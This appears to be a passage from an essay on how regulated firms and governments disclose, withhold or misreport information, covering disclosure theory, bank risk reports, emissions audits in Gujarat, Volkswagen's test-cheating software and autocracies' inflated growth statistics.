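Unraveling also depends on readers assuming the worst when an actor says nothing. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in the laboratory. A sender chose whether to reveal private information, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or had not disclosed. The experimenters also asked both players what they believed, to tell whether a receiver who trusted silence too much had misjudged the sender or had failed to act on a correct belief.

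Senders revealed good information and withheld bad information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Both their stated beliefs and their actions were too generous, which made withholding profitable. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and those who expected a more generous response to silence withheld more.

In the earlier example, actors are spread from 0 to 100, disclosure is free, and everyone has a result. If readers rate silence at 30, every actor below 30 stays silent, and the silent group's true average is 15, so readers overrate it by 15 points. If they discovered this and lowered their rating to 15, the new average would be 7.5, and enough such feedback could lead to complete unraveling. Jin and colleagues found excess trust in silence when readers did not get repeated feedback, which seriously limits how well the result applies to professional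 investors. The limitation matters less for safety reports, because readers may not learn what a silent company knew for years, if ever.

Credulous readers are a good reason for a legal duty to disclose, because they do not protect themselves and an actor with bad results has no reason to correct them.

### Penalties for hiding what one knows

A duty to disclose is easy to evade if the authority cannot tell whether the actor has anything to disclose. The authority can punish actors who are later caught hiding something, but whether this increases disclosure depends on the form of the penalty. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studies sellers who owe damages if they are caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Sellers disclose less often when the damages or the chance of getting caught increase.

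In the earlier example with 100 tested and 100 untested actors, suppose that the actors are selling something, and that a buyer who overpays because of a hidden result recovers half the overpayment on average. Because buyers expect to recover part of their loss, they will pay a silent seller 45 instead of 41, and sellers whose tested value is between 41 and 45 stop disclosing. A seller worth just under 45 owes almost nothing in damages, since it barely overcharged anyone, but it benefits from the higher price, which buyers pay because they expect damages from worse sellers. If buyers could expect to recover more than they had overpaid, hiding a bad result would be unprofitable. A fixed fine paid to the state would also avoid the problem, because it gives buyers no reason to pay a silent seller more.

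The threat of a lawsuit for withholding bad news can also discourage firms from announcing good news (Marinovic and Varas 2016, *No news is good news*). If readers expect a firm with bad news to disclose it, they can take silence as a fairly good sign, so a firm with good news gains less by publishing it. Marinovic and Varas nevertheless conclude that stricter law can be an efficient way to inform investors, particularly when competitors could also use the information.

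### When it pays not to know

Many disclosure rules apply only to what an actor has found out. The FDA, for example, requires companies testing a new drug to report any serious and unexpected adverse experience associated with the drug. But a lot of safety information comes from expensive tests, and a company that never runs a test has no results to report.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model this choice in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, and the following example is based on their set-up. A firm sells a product that costs nothing to make to 100 potential buyers, whose valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The product does each buyer either no harm or harm worth 40, with equal probability, and the firm can run a test to find out which. The firm does not have to compensate anyone for harm. Each buyer is willing to pay her valuation minus the harm she expects,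 and the firm sets the most profitable price.

| What buyers believe | Expected harm | Price | Units sold | Firm's profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product is safe | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Nobody has tested it | 20 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| The product is harmful | 40 | 30 | 30 | 900 | 450 |

If the law requires the firm to disclose any test result, the firm earns 2,500 or 900 after a test, an average of 1,700. Without a test it earns 1,600. The test is therefore worth 100 to the firm, because the firm can set a price that suits the result. If the test costs 120, the firm will not run it and buyers will learn nothing.

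Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and buyers do not expect firms to test. A firm that tests can publish a good result and earn 2,500, or hide a bad one and earn the 1,600 of an untested firm. It earns 2,050 on average, so the test is worth 450. A duty to disclose would reduce that value by 350, because half the time the firm would have to publish a bad result and lose 700.

If testing costs 120, every firm will therefore want to test. Buyers expect this and assume a silent firm's product is harmful, so a firm without a good result to show earns only 900. In this case, all firms test under voluntary disclosure and buyers learn which products are safe, whereas buyers learn nothing under mandatory disclosure.

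Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, called the effect of such rules paradoxical: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". Under a duty to disclose, buyers can believe that a silent firm has no test result, because it would have had to publish one. Firms may prefer the duty for this reason. In the example, each firm earns 1,600 with the duty and 1,580 without it, after paying for the test, while buyers are 50 worse off with the duty.

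But more testing is not always better. If the test costs 300, firms facing voluntary disclosure still run it, because buyers would otherwise assume the worst. Each firm's profit falls to 1,400, which is 200 less than if nobody tested, and buyers gain only 50. Shavell (1994) similarly concludes in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* that voluntary disclosure leads people to gather more information than is worthwhile for society. He therefore favours a duty to disclose for sellers, though buyers may need the right to keep quiet about what they discover, or they would not investigate. Polinsky and Shavell find that either rule can be better for society. In their model, some firms never test because their testing costs are high, so under voluntary disclosure other firms can hide bad results by passing as untested. Voluntary disclosure is better only if the extra good news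 it brings out outweighs the loss of this bad news.

### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

A duty to disclose produces ignorance only if the actor is free to decide whether to test, and the test costs more than a result is worth to an actor that has to publish it. In the example, a firm would run a test costing 50 under either rule. The authority must also have some chance of discovering that a result exists. Otherwise, a firm can test in secret and publish only good results, as it would under voluntary disclosure.

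Ignorance also helps an actor only if readers treat an untested actor as roughly average. Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms already have some idea of their products' risks, consumers will suspect that those that do not test expect worse results. This suspicion makes ignorance less attractive but may not eliminate it. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, consider a homeowner who suspects, after ten years in the house, that there is water beneath its foundations, and who could find out for certain from a surveyor. If she must show the buyer any survey, she may prefer not to commission one, so that the buyer cannot distinguish her house from better ones.

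In Shavell's model, where neither side knows more than the other before the investigation, a duty to disclose gives sellers the right incentive to investigate. Bar-Gill and Porat show that this no longer holds if the seller already has private suspicions. When a house survey is useful mainly for finding repairable damage, the duty leads owners of the worst houses to investigate too little, even though they have the most reason to suspect a problem. They want buyers to mistake their houses for better ones, while owners of good houses investigate too much in order to distinguish theirs.

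As a compromise, Bar-Gill and Porat propose requiring the seller to disclose what she knows, but only after the contract is signed. She would be more willing to commission a survey because a bad result would no longer reduce her price, and the buyer would still learn about the water in time to repair the damage. This works only if the buyer cannot cancel the sale over what the seller discloses. The compromise seems unlikely to work for a dangerous product, because consumers need the warning before they buy it.

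The effect of a disclosure duty also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, even if it took every reasonable precaution. Buyers know the firm will compensate them, so they do not need to know the risk, and the disclosure rule makes no difference. In the example, the test is worth 100 to the firm under either disclosure rule, because the firm needs to know its own costs when it sets a price. The firm would still not run a test that costs 120. This result assumes that the firm can pay, which is doubtful if the harm could exceed everything the firm owns. Under a negligence rule, which holds a firm liable only if it took too little care, Polinsky and Shavell find that the original problem remains.

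Choosing not to test is not always strategic misreporting. If a company skips a cheap test and then reports that it knows of no hazard, its report may differ from what it could easily have learned. But a company that openly says it has not tested misleads nobody, even if it chose ignorance deliberately. A company may also skip a test simply because it is expensive, so regulators cannot infer a developer's motive from, for example, a missing AI risk assessment.

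### When a duty to test solves the problem

If the law requires testing as well as disclosure, the actor can no longer gain by staying ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would clearly be desirable if the government could perfectly control what firms find out. In the example, a law that requires the 120 test leaves firms with 1,580 and buyers with 850, which is 30 more in total than when nobody tests.

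A duty to test can help bring out results even without a duty to disclose. When readers know that every actor has a result, the untested share in Dye's model falls to zero, and nobody can hide bad news by claiming to have no result. Unraveling can then resume if disclosure is cheap and readers are suspicious enough. If readers are not suspicious enough, the law has to require disclosure too.

It is hard to know which tests to require. In the example, information about the product is worth 150 to the firm and its buyers together, so requiring a test that costs more would make them worse off overall. Polinsky and Shavell leave duties to test out of their model because a regulator may not know what a test costs each firm.

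Existing duties to test tend to be narrow. American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must check that a mattress resists a flame of a set intensity for 30 minutes, but need not test it for longer or find out whether its smoke is poisonous. A manufacturer that suspects a problem with the cables or the smoke has the same reason not to investigate as it would with no duty to test at all.

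Letting the actor choose the test can also limit what disclosure reveals. *Test Design* finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. A pass shows that the product met the standard, but not by how much. In that model, a regulator could make the certificates more informative by raising the standard.

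## What do regulated firms report, and what changes when they are checked?

Researchers have independently checked what banks, coal plants, carmakers and textile factories report, and in one Indian state they also changed how reports were checked.

### Banks that need capital report less risk

A bank must hold equity capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses, in proportion to the risks it takes. Houben (2018), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk (Digest Summary)*, explains that regulators usually rely on banks' own risk figures because banks are too complex for them to analyse on their own. For a bank's trading, the main figure is value at risk, a loss the bank expects to exceed only rarely. If its daily value at risk at the 99% level is $10 million, it expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year.

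A higher reported figure means a higher capital requirement, so banks gain by understating the figure. But their trading results can reveal the understatement. Suppose daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, and a bank reports $8 million when the correct figure is $10 million. Its losses will then exceed the reported figure on about eight days in a 250-day trading year instead of two or three. Regulators call these days exceptions, and they raise the capital requirement of a bank that has too many. Because the bank saves capital at once and faces the penalty only later, understating is attractive to a bank that is short of capital.

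Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, used exceptions as their independent measure. They found that banks had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after their equity capital fell. The under-reporting was worse at banks with larger trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most need accurate reports.

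Exceptions, the days when a bank's losses exceed its reported value at risk, do not by themselves show that the bank under-reported on purpose. Banks calculate value at risk from past prices or from assumptions about how much prices move, so even an honest figure will be too low when markets suddenly become more volatile. Banks also tend to lose capital at such times. Begley and colleagues therefore looked at a point in the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly. There is no reason for the effects of market turmoil to change at the same point, and the results there supported the explanation that banks were under-reporting to save capital.

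Exceptions are also weak evidence that a particular bank is misreporting. In a quarter of 63 trading days, the bank that understates its risk by a fifth would have two exceptions on average, but an honest bank has about a 13% chance of having at least two. Counting exceptions works much better across many banks and quarters than for a single bank in a single quarter.

*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) avoided the problem of market shocks by comparing banks that had lent to the same borrower. In a syndicated loan, several banks share one loan and each estimates its risk for the regulator. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. This pattern remained after the analysis allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as some always being optimistic, and it was stronger for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. The low-capital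 banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in loan prices, which suggests that they contained less information. Because nobody knows the true risk of each loan, the comparison cannot show how far each estimate was from it.

### Coal plants under a tighter limit

In July 2014 China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide from existing coal power plants. The limit fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most places, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous regions. Monitors in the plants' chimneys uploaded readings every hour to public websites.

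Karplus and colleagues collected these readings for 256 plants in four provinces and compared them with NASA satellite data. Most of the plants are in dense industrial areas, where satellite data cannot distinguish one chimney from another. The comparison therefore uses only 35 relatively isolated plants, each of which accounts for at least half of the coal-fired generating capacity within 35 kilometres of it.

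| Region | New limit (mg/m³) | Fall in plants' own readings | Fall in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less strict | 200 | 32.5 | 20.8 |
| Strict | 50 | 51 | Close to zero |

The falls are in log points, which are close to percentages when changes are small, but a fall of 51 log points is about 40%. If the plants in the strict regions had really cut their emissions by that much, the satellite should have detected at least part of it.

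This is suspicious, but it does not prove that the plants falsified their readings. Many of them reported breaking the new limit. In the strict regions, the share of hourly readings that met the standard fell from 100% to around 50% after the deadline, so if plants there were falsifying data, they often did not falsify it enough to meet the standard.

The satellite evidence is also less clear than the table suggests. Across all the plants, the simple average of the satellite readings fell by 19% in the strict regions after the deadline and by 16% elsewhere. The improvement is missing only in the statistical analysis of isolated plants, which adjusts for weather, season and each plant's average for the year. This analysis in effect compares the second half of 2014 with the first, so it may miss a gradual clean-up over several years. The two types of measurement also differ, as the chimney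 monitors record the concentration of sulphur dioxide, while the satellite measures the total amount in the air above the area. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, uses suitably cautious wording when it describes the strict standards as "potentially prompting falsification or misreporting of data".

### Office costs that become research

Chinese firms can also gain by overstating their research and development spending. Chen and colleagues describe a programme called InnoCom, under which a firm pays a lower rate of corporate income tax if this spending is a large enough share of its sales. The required share depends on the firm's size.

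Suppose a firm with sales of 100 million yuan must spend 4% of them, or 4 million yuan, on research to cut its tax rate from 25% to 15%. It has a taxable profit of 10 million yuan and actually spends 3.5 million on research. If its accountants reclassify 500,000 yuan of office costs as research, the firm saves 1 million yuan in tax. Its total costs and pre-tax profit stay the same, so nothing else in the accounts looks odd.

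Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) used tax records to study this behaviour in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*. Nobody else measures how much research a firm does, so they had no independent figures to check the reports against. But spending relabelled as research must be taken out of another expense category, and they found that some of it came from administrative spending. By modelling how firms respond to the tax break, they estimated that relabelling accounts for 24.2% of reported research spending. At that rate, a firm that reports 100 yuan of research has spent about 76, so it overstates the true figure by nearly a third.

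Relabelling explains only part of the increase in reported spending. Firms also did more real research, and Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling research would raise a firm's productivity by 9%.

The 24.2% figure depends on the model's assumptions, since nobody checked the firms' invoices. The line between research and administration is also sometimes unclear. If a manager spends half her time on a new product, her firm can reasonably call some of her salary research. But firms report more research when it will get them over the tax threshold, which suggests strategic reporting.

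### A car that behaved differently on the road

To certify a car for sale, a laboratory puts it on rollers and runs it through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised this test and switched the emission controls fully on, so the company did not need to alter the results. In normal driving, the controls did less and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides.

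Gregory Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory emitted many times the legal limit on the road. They published the results in 2014. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems, but in September 2015 it admitted to American regulators that it had installed software to cheat the laboratory tests, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

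A second laboratory test would have exposed Hino's invented results, but Volkswagen's cars would have passed it every time. Each laboratory reading was accurate for a car on rollers. Volkswagen's deception was to present the readings as evidence of how the cars would perform on the road, without telling regulators about the software. *Unwatched Pollution* cites the case as an example of what polluters can do when they can predict how the regulator will monitor them. To catch this kind of deception, an investigator has to measure the product in use, or at least in conditions its maker did not expect.

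### When a factory chooses and pays its auditor

Regulators with too few inspectors often rely on private auditors. If the firm under audit chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason not to report bad news, because doing so may lose the client.

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired its own audit firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

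Plants paid so little for audits that many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying an average of 24,000, and both plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000. A plant that wants a clean report has no reason to pay for real measurements, and an auditor who skips them can charge less than one who takes them. The regulator thought the reports were inaccurate and barely looked at them.

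For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other plants and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover a real audit and leave a small profit.

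Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

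Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some of the plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors had reported 73% as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the colleges found only 19% in that range.

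The colleges' readings did not bunch below the limit. They would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the government had set the limit at a level most plants already met, so neither innocent explanation accounts for the bunching in the auditors' reports. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. Those auditors had probably not measured anything, since a made-up figure just under the limit cost nothing to produce and was unlikely to attract attention.

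| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just within the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just within the limit, according to checkers | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' readings minus checkers' readings (standard deviations) | −0.30 | −0.09 |

The new system eliminated about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance and cut the average understatement by about 70%. Auditors still reported far more plants just within the particle limit than the colleges found in that range, so some auditors were probably still making up figures.

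In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit if the plant was under the new system. This difference can't be explained simply by the new system attracting more honest auditors. It also can't be explained by auditors becoming more honest because they were richer, since a firm had the extra income whichever plant it was visiting. Comparing the same firms' readings with the colleges' readings also suggests more honest reporting under the new system, but that estimate is less precise and could plausibly be due to chance.

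The plants responded to the more accurate reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Air pollution barely changed. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, although they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

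The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mainly the dirtiest ones. They had more reason to do so, since an accurate report was a serious threat only to the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities less than 10% of the time when its inspectors found the plant slightly over the limit, but more than 70% of the time when readings were more than ten times the limit.

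### Which part of the reform worked?

Random assignment, central payment and repeat checks all began at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. When bonuses for accuracy began a year later, reported pollution at plants under the new system immediately rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after falling throughout the first year. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful, although something else may have changed at the same time.

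The parts probably depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would be valuable even with occasional checks. If nobody checked, an auditor with an assigned plant and a fixed fee could collect the fee and make up the readings, or take a bribe. Higher pay does little by itself, but with checks it gives auditors more to lose if they are caught.

Honest auditors can report only on plants that submit an audit. About 30% of plants under the new system submitted none in each year, and the share was similar under the old one. The dirtiest plants had the most to gain by not submitting. The results also cover only two years, and the checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and that the benefit from lower pollution was $7,300, but they call these figures far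 from definitive.

Many other markets have the same conflict of interest. For example, companies usually pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. In 2002 the United States placed auditors of public companies under a new oversight body, but companies still hired their own auditors.

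Taking away a firm's power to choose its auditor may not be enough if the firm can still reward the auditor in other ways. Chinese local governments did not choose the firms that ran their air monitors, but they could buy other services from those firms. An audit reform therefore has to cover all the auditor's business with the client, including contracts the auditor hopes to win later.

### Checks that move the problem

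A check can also change when firms pollute, as it does around the American air monitors that run once every six days, on a schedule the EPA publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 and found that particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on the other five, which all had similar levels. An average of only the monitored days is therefore about 1.3% too low.

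The monitoring schedule appears to cause the gap. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around monitors that ran on the same six-day schedule but measured hazardous pollutants with no legal limit to enforce. Where the EPA retired a six-day monitor, the gap disappeared.

The bias was 1.3% overall, but it exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual standard, and was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. Counties with the largest bias tended to have many wood-product factories, which usually run well below capacity and can easily shift their production to another day.

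It is less clear who was responsible for the lower pollution on monitored days. The EPA penalises counties rather than individual factories for breaking the standard, so a factory would gain little by polluting less unless others did too. Local governments were 10% more likely to issue public pollution warnings on monitored days, so they may have helped to coordinate the factories. The satellite passes over only once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., so it can miss pollution that factories move to the evening.

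Random monitoring days could be hard to implement because staff have to collect and analyse the filters from each monitor, and a local government that knew the dates could warn polluters. More frequent monitoring may be easier. Around monitors that ran every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The EPA estimated in 1993 that monitoring a site costs about $41,000 a year if done every day and $21,000 if done every sixth day.

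A continuous monitor leaves no unwatched days, but the operator can still switch it off. The Acid Rain Program, which limits emissions from American power plants, discourages this. Eric Zou, who wrote *Unwatched Pollution*, told Resources Radio that if a plant has too many missing readings, the regulator fills the gaps with the highest value from the preceding days. Very few readings are missing. By contrast, the regulator ignored the days that the Jersey City monitor missed.

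### When the product is hard to measure

In Gujarat, a checker could repeat an auditor's reading a few days later with the same instrument in the same chimney. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proved little, but over many readings the researchers could tell which auditors were accurate. There is no agreed instrument for measuring the risks of a complicated loan or an AI model, and two honest experts can disagree about them. If a regulator paid auditors to agree with a second expert, the auditors would have a reason to report what they expected that expert to conclude rather than what they believed.

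Figures that are hard to verify are easier to skew, which is probably why Plosser and Santos found a stronger pattern for loans that were hard to assess. Comparing several assessments of the same product, as they did, can reveal a bias that follows the assessors' interests even if nobody knows the right answer. But it will not reveal a bias that all the assessors share, such as a wish to keep the same client happy.

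An alternative is to wait and see whether a firm's predictions come true. Value at risk is useful to investigators because it can be compared with later losses. A bank that reported only that its risk was "moderate" could not be checked this way. The method is much less useful for rare disasters. If a firm puts the yearly chance of a serious accident at 1 in 1,000 and the true chance is 1 in 100, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without an accident. Regulators of products with such risks would also need to ask for predictions about smaller, more common failures.

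Complexity also makes it harder to keep auditors independent. An auditor needs time to understand a complicated firm, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that regulators could assign auditors for longer than a year. But a longer assignment also gives the firm more time to win the auditor over, which makes the first recheck by someone else more important.

If a product behaves differently during a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, an independent tester who repeats the firm's procedure will get the same misleading result. The tester must be free to choose different conditions and have access to the product as customers use it. The regulator must also be willing to act on the findings, since plants in Gujarat that expected only a mild penalty for a bad report went on polluting much as before.

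## Do politically open systems produce truer reports?

Unlike a textile plant in Gujarat, which a regulator can shut down, a national government that publishes its own growth rate has no regulator above it, so false figures usually come to light through journalists, opposition politicians, judges, foreign lenders or researchers. How freely these people can work depends on political openness, meaning how contested elections are, how free the press is and how easily outsiders can obtain and check official data.

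Political openness makes misreporting more likely to be exposed, which should reduce the bias in official reports. It also changes the audience for those reports. A president who faces re-election has to please voters, whereas a dictator may need only the army and a few foreign lenders. If voters want a different figure than the army and lenders do, openness can also change the direction of the bias.

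Elected governments and autocrats both face audiences that mostly want high economic growth. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), an early draft of his study of national growth figures, points out that when growth is slow, an elected government can lose votes, and an autocrat can lose the support of the military or face protests in the streets. Both would like to report a high figure, so openness should mainly affect how much they dare to exaggerate.

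Autocracies can also punish accurate reporting, which gives statisticians a reason to falsify their figures. The Soviet government executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census because it found their results unsatisfactory.

### Growth seen from space

The published version of Martinez's study compares officially reported growth with night-time lights in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. The draft covers 179 countries up to 2008 and explains the method in detail.

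Satellites record the brightness of each patch of land, a little under a square kilometre, on a scale from 0 to 63. Martinez compared each country's average brightness in each year with the GDP its government reported. He measured political openness with an index from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties around the world. He rescaled the index to run from 0 for the freest countries to 6 for the least free.

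He then estimated how much reported GDP rises when a country gets brighter. The calculation allows for lasting differences between countries and for events that affect the whole world in a given year, so a country does not look suspicious merely because it is dark or poor. A 1% increase in light went with about 0.24% more reported GDP in the freest countries and about 0.31% more in the least free. If the same increase in light reflects the same real growth, the least free countries overstate their growth by about 30%.

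The published article estimates that autocracies overstate growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. An economy that grows by 2% a year is 49% bigger after 20 years, but appears 70% bigger if it reports 2.7% each year.

The result depends on the assumption that, without manipulation, a given increase in light would go with the same increase in GDP under any political system. Autocracies may really grow faster or slower than democracies, and may be darker at the same level of income, without biasing the result. But it would be biased if growth in an autocracy produced less extra light than the same growth in a democracy.

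The method also detects only exaggeration proportional to growth. If an autocracy added one percentage point to its growth rate every year, Martinez could not distinguish this from a real difference in growth between political systems. Nor can the exaggeration be proportional every year, because a government that multiplied its growth by 1.35 during a recession would make the recession look deeper. The 35% is best read as an average over many countries and years, most of them years of growth.

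Correcting for misreporting changes which political systems seem good for growth. Martinez said in a 2022 interview with the Harris School of Public Policy that democracies made up five of the 20 fastest-growing economies from 1992 to 2013 on the official figures, and ten after the adjustment. In the draft, China's economy more than triples between 1992 and 2008 in its official statistics, but grows to slightly less than two and a half times its 1992 size after the correction.

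### Do changes in regime change the figures?

Countries differ in many ways besides their politics, so a more demanding test compares the same country at different levels of freedom. Martinez gave each country its own normal relationship between light and GDP and checked whether it shifted when the country's freedom score changed. In this test, countries in the least free category exaggerated growth by about 22% relative to the freest. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because a gap of that size would occur by chance about 9% of the time, and at most of the intermediate scores the difference from the freest countries was too small to distinguish from zero.

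Overstatement of growth is concentrated among the most repressive governments. In the draft's comparison of Freedom House's three broad groups, countries rated "not free" exaggerate growth by 11% on average, while those rated "partially free" do not differ clearly from free ones. At the bottom of the scale, the exaggeration is 39%. The accuracy of growth statistics may therefore improve less when a flawed democracy becomes a strong one than when a country moves away from outright dictatorship.

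Martinez found that the overstatement was larger in years when night-time lights showed slow growth, and in the year before an election. Autocrats also seem to exaggerate the parts of GDP that others cannot check. When Martinez repeated the analysis for each kind of spending that makes up GDP, he found the pattern in investment and government spending, where statisticians rely on information from the government. He did not find it in private consumption, which household surveys can check, or in exports and imports, which other countries also record.

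### Do lights mean the same thing everywhere?

The most serious objection is that light is a poor and uneven measure of growth. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) shows that the relationship between light and GDP varies with the size of the area, between cities and the countryside, over time and between satellite systems. The paper is a critique of a different practice, measuring the relationship in one place and using it to estimate growth elsewhere. But if the relationship varies that much, it could easily vary between democracies and autocracies too.

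Satellites miss most small lights. In one experiment in a dark wilderness, a satellite detected nothing until researchers switched on a bank of 1,000-watt lamps, and it detected those on only half the nights. Satellites are best at detecting the spread of lighting to new areas. Across 3,109 American counties from 2012 to 2019, Gibson and colleagues found that GDP rose with the area that was lit, but hardly at all with the brightness inside it. If a country grew because offices in its existing cities became busier, its income would rise much more than its light. If autocracies tended to grow in this way, they would appear to overstate their growth even if they reported every figure honestly.

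Gibson and colleagues also reanalysed the data set that Martinez's draft relies on. Its original users reported that their model explained 77% of the changes in GDP within countries over time, but the share fell to 21% without the global ups and downs that the model accounted for separately. A measure this noisy can still reveal an average difference between large groups of countries, but it cannot show that a particular government lied in a particular year.

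Martinez replies that such differences did not account for the result. It held when he allowed for changes in the mix of industries, urbanisation, access to electricity, the concentration of activity in a few places and the replacement of satellites. Differences in income and in the quality of statistical offices did not explain it either. These checks cover only differences that somebody has measured. The breakdown by type of spending is more persuasive, because if autocracies simply produced less light for each unit of growth, their trade and private consumption should look inflated as well.

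Many autocracies are poor, and a poor country with a weak statistical office may get its figures wrong without meaning to. Angrist, Goldberg and Jolliffe (2021), in *Why Is Growth in Developing Countries So Hard to Measure?*, compared several data sources and used audits by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They found no support for the view that developing countries on average manipulate growth more, or measure it less accurately, than developed ones. The estimates for developing countries were more scattered, which the article attributes to problems such as outdated methods and large informal economies, but this scatter produces errors in both directions. Poverty alone therefore does not seem to cause consistent overstatement, which makes it a less likely explanation for Martinez's finding. However, the study did not compare democracies with autocracies, so it does not test his finding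 directly.

### A fixed amount or a percentage?

Two years before Martinez's first draft, Magee and Doces (2015), in *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, also compared official growth with night lights. They estimated that dictatorships overstate annual growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Martinez's 35% estimate is within that range for a country whose true growth rate is 2%, where it implies an overstatement of 0.7 points. For a country growing at 8%, however, it implies 2.8 points, almost twice the top of the range.

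The studies also disagree about whether autocracies report more growth than their night lights would predict. Magee and Doces found that they do, but Martinez found in his own data that more autocratic countries reported slightly less. He attributes the difference to Magee and Doces not controlling for lasting differences between countries. He also considers this comparison a poor test of honesty, because it mixes manipulation with every other reason why autocracies might differ in growth or lighting. He therefore relies on the relationship between growth in light and growth in GDP instead.

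Both methods support the same conclusion about direction, but they reach it in incompatible ways, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Martinez also revised his own estimate of the exaggeration in the most autocratic regimes, from between 15% and 30% in the draft to 35% in the published version. It seems safe to conclude that the most closed governments overstate growth on average, but not to reduce any one country's reported growth rate by a set percentage.

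### Missing figures and false ones

A government that dislikes a figure can also decline to publish it. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2011) counted how much economic data countries make available through the World Bank's main statistical collection and found that democracies supply more. This is evidence about withholding, not about whether the figures that autocracies do supply are true.

Voters and lenders can see when a figure is missing, but they may never notice that one is false. If a government publishes no unemployment rate for three years, people will wonder why, whereas a made-up rate of 5% raises fewer questions. A government under pressure to be transparent may therefore switch from withholding figures to falsifying them, which would raise its score on an index that counts published figures.

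Gaps in reporting also complicate the comparison with night-time lights, which needs a reported figure for each country and year. If the most secretive governments publish nothing, they drop out of the sample, and nobody can say whether they would have exaggerated more than the rest.

Falsification works best on facts that people cannot observe for themselves. Most people cannot tell whether the economy grew by 2% or 3% last year, but they notice prices. *Governments manipulate official Statistics* (Briviba, Frey and colleagues, 2024) cites a report in The Economist that a group of researchers put Turkish inflation at 160% in 2022, when the official rate was 79%, and that seven in ten Turks in a survey believed the researchers. Martinez's draft mentions evidence that Argentine households also made sensible allowances for inflation figures they had reason to distrust. He told the Harris School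 that even a government as closed as Venezuela's could not hide an economic collapse from the people living through it.

### When governments report too little

Governments that overstate growth to look competent may understate deaths for the same reason. *Regime type and data manipulation* (2024) tested this with figures from the COVID-19 pandemic for nearly every sovereign state.

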